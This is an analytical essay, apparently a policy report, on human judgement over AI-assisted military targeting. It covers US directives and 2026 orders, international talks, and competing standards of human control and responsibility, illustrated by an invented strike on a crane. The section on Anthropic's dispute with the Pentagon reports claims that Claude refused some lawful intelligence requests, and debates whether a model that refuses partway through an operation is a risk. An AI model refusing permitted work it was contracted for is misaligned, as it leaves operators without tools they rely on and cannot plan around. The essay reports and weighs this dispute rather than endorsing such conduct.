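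Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can supply both estimates. For example, a program might count four mobile phones in a house beside a launcher and report four residents. If only half the residents carry phones, eight people are at risk. A language model might also report that the launcher is about to fire when it is in fact waiting for repairs. Even a commander who weighs the two estimates carefully would then underestimate the harm and overestimate the advantage.

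The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on their equipment. A staff that can get a new satellite picture within minutes has a weaker excuse for using an old one than a staff that would have to wait a day. Better software can therefore raise the standard of checking that the law requires, even if a force bought it to save time.

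The protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the duty covers planners as well as the officer who gives the final approval. It is less clear whether the duty covers an analyst who classified a building months earlier, or an engineer who set an image model's threshold for a match.

Courts judge an attacker by what he reasonably believed at the time. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. A commander who relied on a mistaken machine-written assessment could make a similar defence. That defence would be weaker if he knew the model performed badly in snow or had never asked how often it was wrong.

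### Directive 3000.09 and the software behind the weapon

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

Many officials have read more into this phrase than it contains. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive explains that it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. He suggests dropping the term "loop", partly because it falsely implies continuous human control.

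The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. If an officer orders a missile to hit the launcher at the northern crossroads, she has selected a particular target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. If she sends a drone to destroy any SA-20 launcher in the valley, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. Three senior officials generally have to approve such a drone before formal development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

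Whether the directive covers targeting software depends on where the software runs.

| Arrangement | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters software ranks launchers and an officer picks one | Apparently outside the directive, because the software is not itself a weapon system | None |
| A weapon's own software ranks targets and its crew picks one | Semi-autonomous weapon | None |
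| A supervised gun shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Autonomous weapon, exempt from senior review as local defence | None |
| A drone hunts any SA-20 launcher in a valley | Autonomous weapon | Twice |

The first two programs could be identical, but only the crew's version would have to meet the directive's requirements for realistic testing, a readily understandable display and data sources that staff can audit. The officer in the headquarters may have none of these protections and still face the same risk of approving a wrong target.

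The term "weapon system" could be read more broadly. The Pentagon's dictionary includes the equipment and people that a weapon needs to work, which arguably covers the software that finds a missile's target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but it could also overwhelm the reviewers, since weather databases and fuel planners support strikes too. A workable boundary might include only software that proposes a specific object as a target.

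Other Pentagon rules cover intelligence software, but they are weaker. A 2021 memo on responsible AI calls for oversight and monitoring of AI systems in general. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review, told KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction". Four of the ten project officials in the review reported that their requirements did not align with the memo.

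The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged officials to use the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Public accounts do not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the directive's 2023 text is the best available guide to the policy.

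### The orders of 2026

The Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, not from NSPM-11. The strategy makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models. It also requires "any lawful use" language in every new contract for AI services within 180 days, and rejects models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications.

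The strategy's public text does not require a human decision at any stage. It does not cancel Directive 3000.09, but it orders the department's AI office to align existing AI policy with the new priorities. A language model built into a weapon would still have to satisfy the directive's testing rules. A model that drafts assessments in a headquarters faces fewer fixed requirements, and these are the easiest to waive.

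NSPM-11 is more balanced. It calls for reliable and controllable AI and orders officials to develop standard testing methods within 120 days. It also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but it does not specify who must answer for a mistaken strike abroad. Even on civil liberties, the campaign group EPIC dismissed its assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

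The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had covered the earlier stages. It prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. It also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried an adequate warning. Trump's memorandum called for a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so similar rules may exist out of public view.

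US targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction as the strategy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Bloomberg News reviewed a revision the Pentagon approved in April but did not release. A new chapter envisions replacing systems in which a person initiates actions with ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

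A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This and the doctrine can both be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical. If choosing where a drone looks is not critical, an AI agent could make that choice without contradicting the official.

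Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These provisions would help Congress notice a change in weapons policy, but they do not require a report when software takes over part of an intelligence assessment. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December 2026 that congressional support for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command was in doubt.

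### Anthropic's two limits

While the Pentagon was writing these orders, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried to limit the Pentagon's use of the model by contract. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's court petition. According to the petition, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

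On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military must make operational decisions but said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

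The Pentagon argued that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it to. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. If this is accurate, the Pentagon encountered the problem in intelligence work, well before any decision about whether to fire.

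Two courts have reached different results under the two laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government was punishing criticism | A company can be a risk because of what it does, even with good motives |

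In California, Judge Rita Lin found no reasonable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In Washington, a federal appeals court majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Formosa Deportiva reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the sort of danger for which Congress allowed blacklisting.

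On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

The Pentagon has a fair point that a commander cannot plan an operation around software that might refuse partway through. The Pentagon could have switched to another model without labelling the company a risk, but Claude might then have returned inside a contractor's product. Henderson's objection is also strong, because a restriction that a supplier discloses before signing is much easier to plan for than hidden sabotage.

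The courts are deciding questions about procurement and free speech, not whether a person must approve a strike. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare, as publicly described, has about the same scope as Directive 3000.09. It would not prevent Claude from summarising the reports on a launcher and recommending it as the top target if an officer then approved the attack.

### What a supplier's contract can control

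A supplier can promise that its model has passed certain tests, name the conditions in which it works, prohibit some uses and train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also stop providing updates if the customer breaks the agreement.

The supplier has much less control over what happens to the model's answers. An analyst might ask for a summary of forty reports about vehicles near a crossroads and use it in a weekly briefing. A program could send the same request and pass the answer to an armed drone. The model receives the same words in both cases, so it cannot reliably enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. To enforce one, the supplier would need to inspect the whole chain of software, which a military customer is unlikely to allow on a classified network.

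NSPM-11 further reduces suppliers' power. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a system during a battle, but it also removes the supplier's most effective way to enforce its terms. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this order as aimed at companies that want to limit the government's use of their products.

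Competition also weakens a single company's restrictions. The Pentagon now has several approved suppliers and can turn to another if one refuses a task. "Any lawful use" clauses leave the limits on use to the law, which does not ban either targeting software or autonomous weapons as such.

Contracts could do more to assign routine responsibilities. After the Minab strike, it emerged that Palantir and some of Maven's users had different ideas about who should catch outdated records. A contract could state who must check the age of each record and what the software does when a record is too old. It could also require the supplier to report error rates for each new version. The military would still decide whether to use force, and its officers would have better information.

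### Red Cross, British, NATO and Chinese positions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urges states to adopt binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean setting limits in advance instead of approving each shot. A 2024 British directive, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, including intelligence and planning software. NATO's similarly broad 2021 principles of responsible use call for human responsibility and traceable systems, but leave each ally to decide what that means in practice.

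In 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Under its definition, a weapon had to meet several criteria, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it had started. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. Such a ban would not cover a drone with an off switch or software that ranks targets for an officer.

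Britain's rules therefore cover more of the earlier stages than the others do, while the ICRC's proposals are the strictest on weapons. China's definition is of little practical use for the earlier stages or for weapons.

### The UN talks of November 2026

States discussed a treaty at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

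The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority was enough. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, cites The Guardian in reporting that Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

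The conference compromised by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument completed by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, since states have agreed to draft an instrument for the first time in more than a decade of talks, but any one state can still block a treaty.

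Even a treaty that every state accepted might not cover intelligence software, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Negotiators could interpret "judgement" to include how much the person knew about the machine's evidence, which might bring such software under the treaty.

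### Three standards applied to one target

Three proposed standards describe good human involvement, and an invented case shows how they differ. At 11:40 p.m., an image model marks a long vehicle beside a farm as an SA-20 launcher. A language model generates a summary that describes the launcher as preparing to fire and cites three reports, all from one witness. Ranking software places the vehicle first among 40 targets. A duty officer reads the summary for 90 seconds and approves the strike. The vehicle is a mobile crane, and the missile kills two farm workers.

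The first standard, meaningful human control, has no agreed definition. In a strict version, the person who approves an attack must understand the target and its surroundings, have time to think, and be free to refuse. The duty officer was free to refuse, but she had no indication that the three reports shared a source and could not have found out in 90 seconds. The strike therefore fails this version of the standard, even though a human was in the loop.

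Hepworth and colleagues object that the concept of meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. This is a real difficulty in missile defence, where nobody has time to study each incoming missile. The objection is weaker in the crane case, because a staff could usually wait ten minutes for a new picture.

They propose a second standard, meaningful human command. It draws on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose the method. Someone applying this standard would start with the order the commander gave before the software began its search. If he had written only "find and rank launchers", he exercised too little command. If he had instead required confirmation from two independent sources and ruled out targets beside occupied buildings, the software broke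 his order when it counted one witness as three.

This standard covers the earlier stages much better, because a commander's instructions can govern where sensors are pointed and what evidence counts. However, it has a serious weakness, because mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A careful order also doesn't protect against a mistake nobody foresaw unless someone checks again before the strike.

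Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, offer a third approach, which grades the human role by the system's autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Interpret and validate its output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Question its assumptions and logic |
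| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Intervene at set points and hold enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within approved missions | Build in ethical limits and accountability beforehand |
| 5. High | Directs itself in complex environments | Test it before use and set limits through institutions and doctrine |

The crane example involves at least two levels. The image model and the written summary were assistive, while the ranking was advisory, so the duty officer should have questioned the assumptions behind it. If the software had also redirected a drone on its own to photograph the farm, that step would be level 3. A force using these levels should grade each stage separately, because a single grade for the whole system would hide the differences.

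Annett and Giordano also want compulsory human checkpoints when risk crosses a set threshold, and logs that others can audit. A checkpoint for every target near a building would at least have required a second look at the crane. However, they provide no test for when an advisory system has become supervisory in practice, for example because officers approve everything it ranks first. They also accept human involvement "through upstream design authority", which at the highest levels could mean that nobody examines the individual target. They propose their model but report no trial of it.

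### Who would be responsible

The choice of standard changes where an inquiry into the crane strike would start.

| Standard | Who answers first | When others share responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The duty officer who approved the strike | The commander, if he gave her too little time or information |
| Meaningful human command | The commander who gave the order | Testers, if they wrongly certified that the software could follow it |
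| Graded model | The officer assigned to question the ranking | Designers and senior officials, if they set the checkpoint badly or left it out |

The first standard could be unfair to the duty officer. She is the easiest person to identify because her name is beside the approval, but she did not choose the sources, write the summary or decide that she would have 40 targets to review. The second makes it harder for a commander to blame a junior officer, although he could still claim that nobody had warned him about the software. The third fits how the work is divided, but it can spread responsibility among so many people that nobody accepts it. Annett and Giordano list this diffusion among the risks of conditional autonomy.

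None of these standards is law. Under existing law, a state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces and may owe reparations even if no individual committed a crime. An attack on civilians, by contrast, is generally a war crime only if the attacker acted with intent or knowledge, although some courts have also accepted recklessness. Commanders can be guilty if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes. An honest mistake about a crane would probably not lead to a conviction.

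AI systems make it easier for several people to share in such honest mistakes. The duty officer trusted the summary, the analyst responsible for the language model trusted the label, and the commander trusted both of them to check. Each had some reason to do so, and together they killed two people without anyone examining the evidence.

A force could reduce this problem without a new treaty by naming a person responsible for each stage of a target's record: the label, the assessment, the ranking and the approval. In the crane case, the person responsible for the assessment would answer for treating one witness as three, the duty officer for approving after 90 seconds, and the commander for the number of targets he expected her to review. These failures would usually call for discipline, retraining or a change of procedure rather than prosecution. But naming people would not help if the same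 analyst had to sign 1,000 assessments a day, because she could not have read the evidence behind most of them.
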